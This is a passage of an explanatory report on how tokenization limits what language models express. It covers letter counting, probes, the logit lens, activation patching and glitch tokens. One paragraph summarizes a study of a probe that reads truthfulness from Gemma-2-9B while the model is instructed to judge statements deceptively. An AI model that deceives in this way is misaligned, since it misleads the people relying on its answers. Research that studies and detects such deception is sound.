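# When language models cannot put into tokens what they represent internally

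## From text to tokens to vectors and back

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often words or parts of words, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In between, it computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A vector can represent something that no token names, and the model may never have learned a useful vector for some tokens. These mismatches cause some of the best-known oddities of chatbots, such as wrong letter counts for common words, erratic replies to certain obscure strings, and repeated attempts at an emoji that does not exist.

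*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines a language model as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary. The steps inside that function are easiest to follow in a real model processing a short text. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards but shares its basic design with its successors. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a web page that runs GPT-2 live, and one of its example texts is "Data visualization empowers".

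### Into tokens

The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens and joins tokens back into text. It splits "Data visualization empowers" into four tokens: "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". The space before a word is part of that word's first token.

The cuts come from byte-pair encoding, a procedure that developers run on a large sample of text before they train the model. In the version that GPT-2 introduced, the vocabulary starts with 256 entries, one for each possible value of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. The procedure counts every pair of neighbouring entries in the sample, adds the commonest pair to the vocabulary as a new entry, treats that pair as one unit from then on, and counts again. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a Luganda language model built from scratch, writes one round roughly like this:

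(a, b) = the pair with the highest Freq(a, b, C)

Vₖ₊₁ = Vₖ ∪ {ab}

C is the sample and Vₖ is the vocabulary after k rounds. The final vocabulary has 8,192 entries in the Luganda project and 50,257 in GPT-2. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical size of 50,000 to 200,000.

Because the merges are based on frequency, token boundaries need not follow syllables or meaning. *How to count tokens with tiktoken* (Sanders, 2022) shows that OpenAI's tokenizer, tiktoken, splits "tiktoken is great!" into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Ordinary English splits into longer tokens, and OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token.

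Each token has a number, its id, and the model receives only the ids. A public copy of Sanders's notebook, *adds tiktoken example*, lists the ids 83, 1134, 30001, 318, 1049 and 0 for the sentence about tiktoken. The number 30001 doesn't show that "token" has five letters or starts with a t, so a model has to learn such facts from its training text.

### Through the layers

The model uses each token's id to look up a row in a table. That row is a learned vector called the token's embedding. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows that the table in a GPT-2-type model has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. GPT-2 adds a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's place in the text. "Data visualization empowers" is four tokens, so it enters the first layer as four vectors.

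Each layer adds to these vectors and replaces nothing. If h is the vector at one position, then

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so when " em" comes before "powers", the vector at "powers" can represent the whole word "empowers". The feed-forward network processes each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state. What one layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

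### Back to a token

After the last layer, the next token depends directly on one vector only, the one at the final position, "powers". The model rescales this vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token:

logits = W_U · norm(h)

A logit is one token's score. Softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

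T is the temperature. In an example vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 70.5, 26.0 and 3.5 percent. At T = 0.5, the top token's probability rises to 87.9 percent.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Most systems instead draw a token at random from the distribution, often after discarding all but the k most likely tokens (top-k) or all but the smallest set whose probabilities reach some total p (top-p). If the system draws " users", the tokenizer turns the token into text, the system adds the token to the input, and the model runs again on five tokens. This repeats until the system draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

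GPT-2 reuses its embedding table as the unembedding matrix, an arrangement called tied weights. The unembedding still does not undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers would do best to map each token to its likely successor, such as "Barack" to "Obama", rather than back to itself. The vector at each position has to change from a description of the current token into a prediction of the next one.

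### What counts as faithful expression

Converting a vector to a token discards a great deal of information. The hidden state consists of 768 numbers, while one choice among 50,257 tokens carries at most 15.6 bits. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that let models compute without words, lists this "discretization bottleneck" among the structural limits of token-by-token generation. The reader gets only the tokens, but the model loses less because later positions can still use the intermediate vectors of earlier ones through attention.

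In this report, a model's output expresses its hidden state faithfully if a reader could recover what that state represents about the matter in question, such as a letter count or the choice of an emoji. The output doesn't have to convey all 768 numbers, which no short answer could do. The standard applies to the output as a whole, so a model may use twenty tokens to express something that has no single token.

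Faithfulness is also separate from truth. If the hidden state holds a wrong count and the model writes that count, the answer is faithful but false. A model that holds the right count but writes a different one has failed to express what it represents. A lucky guess is true but not faithful, because the hidden state held no answer for it to express.

### No single token is not the same as no such character

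With most current tokenizers, a model can write a character that has no token of its own. Computers store text in UTF-8, an encoding that gives each character one to four bytes, so a model whose vocabulary contains every byte can spell any string in Unicode, the international catalogue of characters.

*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known model families by how their tokenizers use bytes. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen and Llama 3 use byte-level tokenizers, whose tokens may begin or end in the middle of a character. Gemma 1 to 3 and the first two Llama generations use byte-fallback tokenizers, in which ordinary tokens contain whole characters and single-byte tokens cover the rest. The paper's example is the multiocular o, a letter that appears in a single 15th-century manuscript. Gemma 3 has no token for it and spells it with three byte tokens, EA, 99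 and AE.

So a missing token usually makes the token sequence longer, sometimes much longer. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) explains that a byte-level tokenizer needs three tokens for every character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, if its training sample contained too little of that script.

A model that can spell a character from smaller tokens may still spell it wrong. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary with tokens for parts of characters can also produce byte sequences that are not valid text. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 355 million parameters on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, then gave it the start of a sentence and the first part of a character that had no token of its own. The model completed the intended character 60.30 percent of the time. In a separate test without context, it scored 96.21 percent on common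 characters for producing bytes in a valid pattern, by a lenient measure that gives credit for unfinished characters. Producing a valid character is evidently easier than producing the right one. The model is far smaller than any current chatbot, so the 60 percent figure is not an estimate for chatbots, but it does show that a model can fail to express a character that its vocabulary allows.

No model can output a character that does not exist. Unicode, for example, has no seahorse emoji, so no sequence of bytes will display one.

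### Where expression can fail

Expression can break down at several places along this path.

1. The input hides the letters. A model that receives ids has no direct view of how many r's "strawberry" contains.
2. Training never shaped a token's vector. Byte-fallback vocabularies, for instance, contain byte tokens for plain Latin letters, which ordinary tokenization never produces because those letters have regular tokens too. Vocabulary entries that appeared rarely or never in training and cause odd behaviour are known as glitch tokens.
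3. The wanted character does not exist. The hidden state may hold a perfectly clear concept, and there are still no bytes for it.
4. The output layer cannot select a token. GPT-2 computes 50,257 scores from 768 numbers, and the rows of the unembedding matrix may lie in such a way that some token never gets the highest score.
5. Later layers override a correct signal. A hidden state halfway through the model favours the right answer, and the layers above add something that outweighs it.

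All of these can produce the same wrong answer, so researchers have to examine hidden states to tell them apart. They have three basic tools for this.

### The probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from hidden states. They run many texts through the model, record the hidden state h at one layer, and label each text with the fact, for example whether a word contains an r. Then, without changing the model, they fit weights w and a constant b so that the sign of w·h + b matches the label. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the fact can be read from the hidden states at that layer.

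A probe's high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe can score well by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which researchers assign labels to words at random. If the probe learns the random labels as easily as the real ones, its score is not evidence that the model represents the property. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) adds that the information may already be present in the input, in which case a good score does not show that the model learned it in training.

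Even information that a model has learned may play no part in its answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, when the model is instructed to judge statements deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into a sum of separate features, to compare the features the probe weighted most with those that most affected the model's True/False answer. The two sets overlapped by only about 12 percent.

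Then they deleted features and counted how many answers changed. Deleting features that appeared on both lists changed 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6 percent, and deleting random ones changed 1 percent. Across five resamples of the data, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 10.5 versus 5.9 percent, so the features that only the probe weighted heavily still had a weak effect. The deletions did not make the model more honest, since 86 of the 90 changed answers in one test went from True to False.

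### Activation patching

Activation patching directly tests whether a hidden state affects a model's answer. Researchers run the model on two texts that require different answers, copy a hidden state from the first run into the same place in the second, and run the remaining layers. If the second answer shifts towards the first, the hidden state has an effect, at least for those texts.

This does not mean we know what the hidden state carries. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found mismatches between what a probe could read from the vectors and what affected the prediction. In the final layer, a probe could read the count well from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction even though a probe recovered little of the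 count.

A null result is weak evidence too, whether the intervention copies information or deletes it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an example in BAGEL, a model that handles images and text. A probe read spatial information from the model, but intervening on either one or sixteen directions in its hidden state had no effect specific to spatial answers. The paper's explanation is that the information is present but entangled with the model's general abilities.

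### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state of a middle layer ℓ, as if the model stopped there:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual output, before any adjustment for temperature. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training or labels. On the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, it often produced nonsense at the early layers, then guesses that gradually settled on the final prediction. After "an aut", for example, its guess changed from "oreceptor" to "oregressive".

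If a token ranks high in the lens, the hidden state already points towards that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The ranking doesn't show whether later layers use this, but patching can test it. A token's absence means even less, because the lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the lens's readings of earlier layers as uninterpretable.

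One of nostalgebraist's own examples shows how much the lens can miss. The text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began the same phrase again. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at that position the lens ranked the word low until the last layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it, either at the earlier position or in a form the lens does not translate.

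## Counting and spelling the letters inside a token

In 2024, "How many r's are in strawberry?" became the standard example of an easy question that chatbots got wrong. In the OpenAI forum thread *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, users reported that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, counted two r's instead of three. One user tried "error", which also has three, and got two again. Yank-Jacobs (2026) estimates in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time.

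Yank-Jacobs gives the token split "st", "raw", "berry". The model receives three ids in place of ten letters. To answer, it needs three facts about spelling and a sum:

r's in "st" + r's in "raw" + r's in "berry" = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3

A model that answers immediately has to finish this within its layers, before it writes the first token of the answer. How much work this takes depends on how the word is split into tokens. Many vocabularies have a single token for a common word with a space in front, in which case the model needs only one fact, the number of r's in that token.

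The failures have two competing explanations. The model may lack information about the letters, because token ids hide them and training text seldom spells out common words. Or its hidden states may represent the letters, perhaps even the count, and the model fails to use them. Yank-Jacobs doubts that tokens are to blame, since "strawberry" is common enough for any of its pieces to be familiar. That objection is weak, because a model can process "berry" millions of times in text that never lists b, e, r, r and y one by one. Probes give better evidence about whether the hidden states represent the letters.

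### How much spelling a model represents

Models can spell quite well when asked to. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, three worked examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", and then a new token to spell. They used only lowercase tokens of at least five letters that begin a word. Meta's LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41 percent of them correctly, while Amber-6.7B, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.86 percent correctly. All four models got the first letter right in more than 94 percent of cases, and accuracy fell with each further letter but stayed above 70 percent through the fifth.

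To find out where the letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui trained probes on the embeddings, one for each letter position. Linear probes could not extract the letters, so they used small three-layer neural networks. These identified the first letter with over 80 percent accuracy in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but accuracy fell steadily for later letters. In Amber, accuracy was much lower even for the first letter.

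They then probed every layer just before the model outputs each letter. For example, after the model has processed "token: t o", the probe is used to predict "k" from the hidden state at the last position. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, rose sharply at what they call a breakthrough layer (a little under halfway up in LLaMA3-8B), and was almost perfect by the top layers.

The scores at the top are unsurprising because the model is about to write "k", so its last hidden state has to indicate "k" wherever the letter came from. The contrast with the embeddings is more useful, since it suggests that a model assembles most of a token's spelling only when the task requires it. The embeddings may still lack the later letters, or they may hold them in a form that these probes could not learn to read from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of tokens.

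Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found rather more letter information in the embeddings. They put words into a sentence containing no question, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and trained linear probes on the word's own tokens in 16 open-weight models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In all 16, the probes predicted the first, last and most frequent letters better than a predictor given only simple facts about the word, such as its length. The embeddings already carried about 73 percent of this extra signal for the last letter and a little over half for the first.

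These probes had an advantage, though, because Acharya and colleagues kept test words out of the training set but not test tokens. A final token like "ing" could occur in both the training and test sets, so the probe may have recognised the token instead of its spelling. Both studies found that embeddings hold part of a word's spelling and that later layers add to it.

A model that never receives letters can still learn some spelling. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that models do so because the tokenizer splits related strings differently. A word may be one token in one place and several shorter tokens in another, and the model can link the two forms through the contexts they share.

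### Counting characters in a line

A model that knows a token's letters must still count them. Models do count characters in at least one task, breaking lines in fixed-width text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model was predicting breaks in the right places.

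The model counts the characters in the current line starting from the embeddings, which carry each token's length in characters. In the first layer, several attention heads attend back to the previous line break. Together they estimate the count by multiplying the number of tokens since the break by about four characters and correcting for tokens longer or shorter than average. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate. Other heads compare it with the width of earlier lines to get the number of characters left, and late layers compare that number with the length of the likely next word. If the word is too long to fit, the model predicts a line break.

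As the count rises from 1 to 150, the model's average hidden state moves along a twisted curve rather than a straight line. The curve lies mostly in six dimensions, and it keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without making the vectors for high counts very large.

Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the model uses this count. They took the hidden state 42 characters into a line and replaced the part that held the count with the average for a different count, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. When they deleted the six dimensions, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting anything else.

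So tokens do not in themselves prevent a model from counting characters, but counting the r's in "strawberry" is harder. Gurnee and colleagues' probes for the character count of a line had a typical error of five characters, which is tolerable in a long line but too large for counting three r's. Each token also has only one length, while the model would need a separate count for every letter a user might ask about. Wrapped text is common in training data, whereas statements of how many r's a word contains are presumably rare.

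### A right count and a wrong answer

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make the boldest case that the information is present but unused. They argue that models often compute the right letter count, which late layers then suppress.

They tested 12 models from the LLaMA 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Half had about 2 to 3 billion parameters and half had 7 to 9 billion, with a base version and an instruction-tuned version at each size. The base models completed prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the most probable next token counted as the answer, so the models could not reason or spell out the word first. The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common across the 10,000 prompts.

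The base models scored close to the 33 percent that guessing would give. Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly every question, and LLaMA models spread their answers about evenly over the three digits. Instruction-tuned models reached around 40 percent, mostly by alternating between "1" and "2". The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the count from the hidden state h:

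z = W · h

W has one row for each possible count, and the highest entry of z is the probe's prediction. They trained a separate probe for each letter at each layer. For the letter p, they collected 1,000 words with no p, 1,000 with one, 1,000 with two, and so on until the supply ran out. No word in the test set appeared in training. They probed Qwen2.5-3B at three places and averaged over the letters:

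| Position of the hidden state | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any single token | The letter's count in that token | Over 90% in the early layers |
| Last token of the word | The letter's count in the word | Over 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | The letter's count in the word | Below 80% |

At the last token of the word, probes were more than 80 percent accurate in most layers of all the models. The probes could read the right count whether or not the model answered correctly.

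To see what happens to this information, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after each attention and feed-forward step. They tracked the gap between the answer the model eventually gave and the right one:

Δp = P(model's answer) − P(right answer)

They did this for about 100 prompts per model, all of which the model answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the gap grew mostly at the very end. These are the average contributions, in percentage points:

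| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, second-last layer | 4 | Negligible |
| Attention heads, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward network, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Finally, they used activation patching to look for the components that carry letter information to the answer. They paired a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" with a corrupted version that had a different word, a different letter or both. They patched hidden states and component outputs from the original run into the corrupted one, one at a time, and measured how far the model's preference for the original answer recovered:

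Δ = logit of the right digit − mean logit of the two strongest wrong answers

recovery = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ original − Δ corrupted)

A recovery of 1 means the copied vector fully restores the preference. No attention layer stood out, but many showed recoveries of under 5 percent, so the letter information seems to reach the answer by many weak routes. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10 to 15 percent, which Datta and colleagues count as further evidence of suppression.

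### Whether the models had computed a count

High probe accuracy at the word is good evidence that the model represents spelling, but much weaker evidence that it has counted the letters. Training a probe only on the letter p specifies which letter to count. If the hidden state at "apple" represents the word's letters in any linear form, the probe can add up the evidence for p and output two, even if the model never counted anything. Accuracy was highest on single tokens, where the number of p's is fixed and the model could have stored it without counting.

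If the model started counting when it reached the word, a question placed before the word should change the word's hidden states. Acharya and colleagues preregistered a test of this. A preceding question made the last letter easier for a probe to read from those states, but so did a meaningless change from "The word" to "In the word", and the question had no measurable effect beyond that. The test covered simple letter properties, not counts, but it suggests that a probe at the word mostly reads what the model stores about the word regardless of the question.

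Probes can also score well for reasons unrelated to letters. Long words tend to contain more of any letter, so in a set with equal numbers of words for each count, a probe can estimate the count from length. It can also use word endings. If "ness" is a token, a probe for s can learn that words ending in it have at least two s's. Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks, on the grounds that a probe cannot memorise words it has never seen, but neither shortcut requires memorising words.

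Acharya and colleagues found such shortcuts in their own first attempt at a counting test. Always giving the most common answer was right 31.1 percent of the time, and predicting the count from word length alone was right 43.9 percent of the time. They rebuilt the set to make length uninformative, but the number of repeated letters in the word still predicted the answer 59 percent of the time. The letter being counted predicted it 46 percent of the time, because about half of the items with the answer three asked about e. Probes beat the best such predictor in only 2 of the 16 models on the original set, but in 14 after a second redesign removed these shortcuts.

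That last result is the best evidence so far that models compute a count. Acharya and colleagues probed the hidden state at the position where the model should answer, and a single probe had to work for any letter the prompt named. The signal was modest, with the best probe scoring about 66 percent, 25.9 points above the 40.4 percent scored by the best predictor without access to the model. About half of the signal remained when the prompt named the letter but did not ask for a count.

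Datta and colleagues' own results fit this picture. Their probes were least accurate at the end of the prompt, the one place where the model needs the count, so some of the letter information evidently never gets there. They call this a "moderate information loss" and still conclude that the model represents the information but fails to use it. But the model can't express information that is missing at that position, however well its last layers work.

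The models may therefore leave fairly little information unused. In the redesigned counting test, probes beat the models' answers by 10 to 15 points at every model size, whereas Datta and colleagues' probes at the word beat their models' answers by nearly 50. Even the 10 to 15 points may overstate the unused information, because the probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples and the model saw three.

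### Suppression or a default answer

The evidence that late layers suppress the right answer has a different weakness, because Datta and colleagues ran the logit lens only on wrong answers. When the answer is wrong, Δp must be positive at the last layer, because the model picked its most probable token. In early layers Δp is usually near zero, because the lens gives digits hardly any probability there. Δp therefore has to rise somewhere in the later layers of any model that answers wrongly, even one that never represented the right count.

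Δp can also grow while the right answer is gaining probability, as long as the wrong answer gains more. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen's last layer raises the probability of its habitual "1" by about 30 percent, and that the layer's attention heads and feed-forward network widen the gap by 17 points. If both figures are percentage points from the same prompts, the right answer gained probability in that layer too.

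A simpler explanation is that the last layers promote a default answer. If Qwen's last layer promotes "1" on every prompt, it hurts when the answer is 2 or 3 and helps when the answer is 1. Repeating the measurement on prompts the model answers correctly would test this. The patching results don't test it, because Datta and colleagues patched only prompts on which the model already preferred the right digit. They also didn't remove the late components to see whether right answers came back.

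Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, did try removal on a related task. The prompt repeats "apple" ten times and asks how often it appears. Each word in the list is one token, so no letters are hidden and only the counting can fail. Llama-3.2-1B always answers 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answers 14.

Probes predicted the right count almost perfectly, but from just 13 prompts that differed only in the length of the list, so a probe that tracked prompt length would have done equally well. In the 3B model, the logit lens showed 10 as the top number going into layer 26 for a list of 10 words, and that layer's feed-forward network changed it to 14. The top number going in was also 10 for lists of 11 and 12 words, so the network may not have been overwriting a correct count. In the 1B model, the feed-forward network at layer 14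 changed the top number from 12 to 8 for every tested length from 8 to 15.

With the network at layer 14 removed, the 1B model never gave the right answer, and it answered 16 instead of 8 for lists of 12 and 15 words. In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the output of the network at layer 26 with its average over lists of different words. The model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11 and 13 for lists of 8 to 12 words. It had previously answered 14 for every list of 10 or more words, and it still did so for a list of 15.

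That is the clearest sign in these studies of a late component hiding a roughly correct count. The result comes from one small model and an unusual format, and the same model counts correctly when commas separate the words. It doesn't apply directly to counting letters, because the model must first retrieve the spelling.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, blames the output layer instead. Qwen3-8B answered 49.3 percent of character-counting prompts correctly when Garcia allowed only the digits 1 to 9 as answers. After Garcia retrained only the nine rows of the unembedding matrix for those digits, accuracy rose to 98.0 percent.

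The last hidden state must therefore contain the count in a readable form, at least on Garcia's prompts. But the nine retrained rows are a linear classifier on that hidden state, in effect a probe installed in the output layer, so their success doesn't show that the original model was close to giving the right answer. The repair was also fragile. In a similar test on counting things mentioned in a passage, it raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when the model could output only digits, but the repaired model got 0 percent when it could write freely.

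### What the errors depend on

If hidden letters were the main problem, errors should depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. Uzan and Pinter built CharBench to test this. They sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, with the same number of each length, and asked seven models to count a given letter, count the distinct letters, or find a letter's first or last position. The models had to reply with only a number.

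Counting a given letter was the easiest task, with an average score of 77.3 percent. GPT-4o scored 89.5 percent, Llama-3.1-405B 81.2 percent and Mistral-7B 71.7 percent. The average scores on the two position tasks were 43.6 and 32.4 percent.

Uzan and Pinter then correlated correctness with properties of each word. For counting a given letter, the averages over the seven models were:

| Property of the item | Correlation with a correct answer |
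|---|---|
| True number of occurrences | −0.307 |
| Length of the word | −0.209 |
| Characters per token | −0.136 |
| Number of tokens | −0.048 |

The true count mattered most. The number of tokens hardly mattered, with a correlation of 0.009 for GPT-4o.

A bias toward low answers would produce this pattern, and Uzan and Pinter found that models tend to undercount. It would also explain why Mistral-7B scores 71.7 percent when the similar-sized models in Datta and colleagues' study score about 33. A letter that occurs in a short English word usually occurs once, so a model that often answers "1" does well on CharBench but no better than chance on a set with equal shares of 1, 2 and 3. Mistral-7B's errors also follow the true count more closely than any other model's, at −0.531, so its score is probably a poor guide to how well it counts.

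Tokenization mattered more when the model had to locate a letter. GPT-4o's errors in the position tasks correlated most strongly with the length of the token containing the letter, at about −0.25. The model seems to have more trouble locating a letter in a longer token, even if it has some information about which letters the token contains.

The weak result for the number of tokens should also be interpreted with care, because that number combines two effects. A word with more tokens gives the model more pieces to add up, but for a given word length, the pieces are shorter and easier to spell. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) partly separated these effects in *SyntaxBench*. They asked eight open-weight models to count all the characters in a string, rather than the occurrences of one letter. Without reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7 percent for words of one token to 46.2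 percent for words of six or more.

Part of that fall must come from length, since words with more tokens are usually longer. Larni and colleagues also tested random strings with the same lengths as the English words. The tokenizers cut the random strings into shorter pieces, with 1.9 characters per token instead of 3.2. The models did better on random strings at every token count the two sets shared. This fits the idea that characters are harder for models to identify inside long tokens, although a random string with the same number of tokens as a word also tends to be shorter.

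CharBench is good evidence against the popular claim that models miscount letters only because of how words are split into tokens. It cannot show whether a model lacks the spelling or has it but does not use it, because the model can default to a low number in either case.

### Letter counting in 2026

The leading chatbots now correctly count the r's in "strawberry". ChatGPT's official account on X announced on April 28, 2026, that ChatGPT could do this. A user promptly asked it about "cranberry", which has three r's, and it answered one, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass …* (2026). When TechRadar tried the same word with GPT-5.5, it answered two. In June, Yank-Jacobs reported that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, found p's in "Google".

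The contrast between "strawberry" and "cranberry" suggests that developers fixed the famous case without improving the general ability. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) makes the same argument from screenshots taken in November 2025 and January 2026. The leading models answered the plain question correctly but got variations wrong, including invented words and a "strawberry" with an extra r.

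These are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how often current chatbots miscount. Chatbots may also answer the same question with or without reasoning, and a model that reasons can first spell out the word, which makes each letter a separate token.

Larni and colleagues measured error rates for recent open-weight models, though again on the task of finding a string's length. With four worked examples and no reasoning, accuracy rose with model size, from 69.8 percent in Qwen3.5-2B to 88.0 percent in the 9B version and 95.8 percent in the 27B version.

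Reasoning seemed to help most with words split into many tokens. Accuracy on words of six or more tokens was 75 percent with reasoning and 46.2 percent without. The two groups did not contain exactly the same models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The benefit was less consistent when the same model was tested both ways. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without reasoning on the easier tasks, and Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes fell from 95.2 to 88.6 percent when it reasoned.

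In one task, Larni and colleagues gave eight models a document of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two character positions. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning, got 6.75 percent right.

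## Glitch tokens that the model barely saw in training

Models miscount letters even in tokens that appeared millions of times in training. Glitch tokens, which appeared rarely or never, cause stranger failures. These tokens exist, but the model has no usable representation for them, which is the reverse of the problem with the missing seahorse emoji.

### The discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding glitch tokens by accident. They were sorting the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, into clusters of related tokens and looking up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same few odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", though they rarely belonged to the clusters.

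In GPT-J, these tokens lie close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.06 away from that average, while the mean distance for all tokens is 1.00. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports the same pattern in the smallest GPT-2 but the opposite in the largest, where these tokens lie farthest from the average.

Rumbelow and Watkins learned little about the strings from web searches, so they asked ChatGPT about them. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it reliably answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

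They then asked a GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50. They judged about 133 of the remaining 374 tokens "truly weird". Many of the others were fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

GPT-3 answered the glitch tokens with evasions ("I can't hear you"), unrelated words and sometimes insults. Its reply to "StreamerBot" was "You're a jerk." Some replies changed between runs even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the same token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several possible next tokens had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors changed which one the model picked.

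Their follow-up shows that a model can copy a string it has never seen, as long as the string's tokens are familiar. They gave GPT-J three examples of copying a string and then a new string to copy. It copied all 100 random English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. The largest GPT-2 copied 43 of the 85.

### How a token misses its training

Many of the strings come from repetitive text that is of little use to a language model. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are Reddit users who posted very often in r/counting, a forum where people count upwards together. The token " davidjl" is the start of another counter's username, davidjl123. Other glitch tokens come from the back ends of online shops, logs of the game Kerbal Space Program, and a Japanese mobile game called Puzzle & Dragons.

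A username attached to thousands of posts appears often enough in the tokenizer's sample to get its own token. Developers then train the model on different text, usually filtered more strictly. If they leave out the counting forum, the username keeps its token but hardly ever appears in training.

Land and Bartolo (2024) provide good evidence for this explanation in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They searched for under-trained tokens in GPT-2 and in two models that reuse its tokenizer but were trained on different data, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2. Both had more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed cases in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

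A second group of models shows the same effect. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B built its tokenizer from The Pile, the same dataset they trained the model on, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in the model. OLMo v1.7 uses nearly the same tokenizer, but its developers trained it on different data, and it had more than 170. The models differ in other ways too, but the mismatch between OLMo's tokenizer data and its training data explains the difference well.

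A string can become a token even if few documents in the tokenizer's sample contain it. Land and Bartolo could trace the strange tokens in StarCoder2, a family of models for code, because its sample is published. One very long token came from a single document that repeated a run of placeholder Latin to illustrate the maximum length of a variable name in Java.

Some tokens are rare in the model's training data even when the tokenizer was trained on the same text. Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and it keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. For example, it had to create " TheNitrome" before it could create " TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever the full username occurs, so the shorter one appears only in the rare text that contains " TheNitrome" without "Fan".

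### A poor input vector and a weak output row

Too little training damages both a token's embedding and its row in the unembedding matrix, but in different ways.

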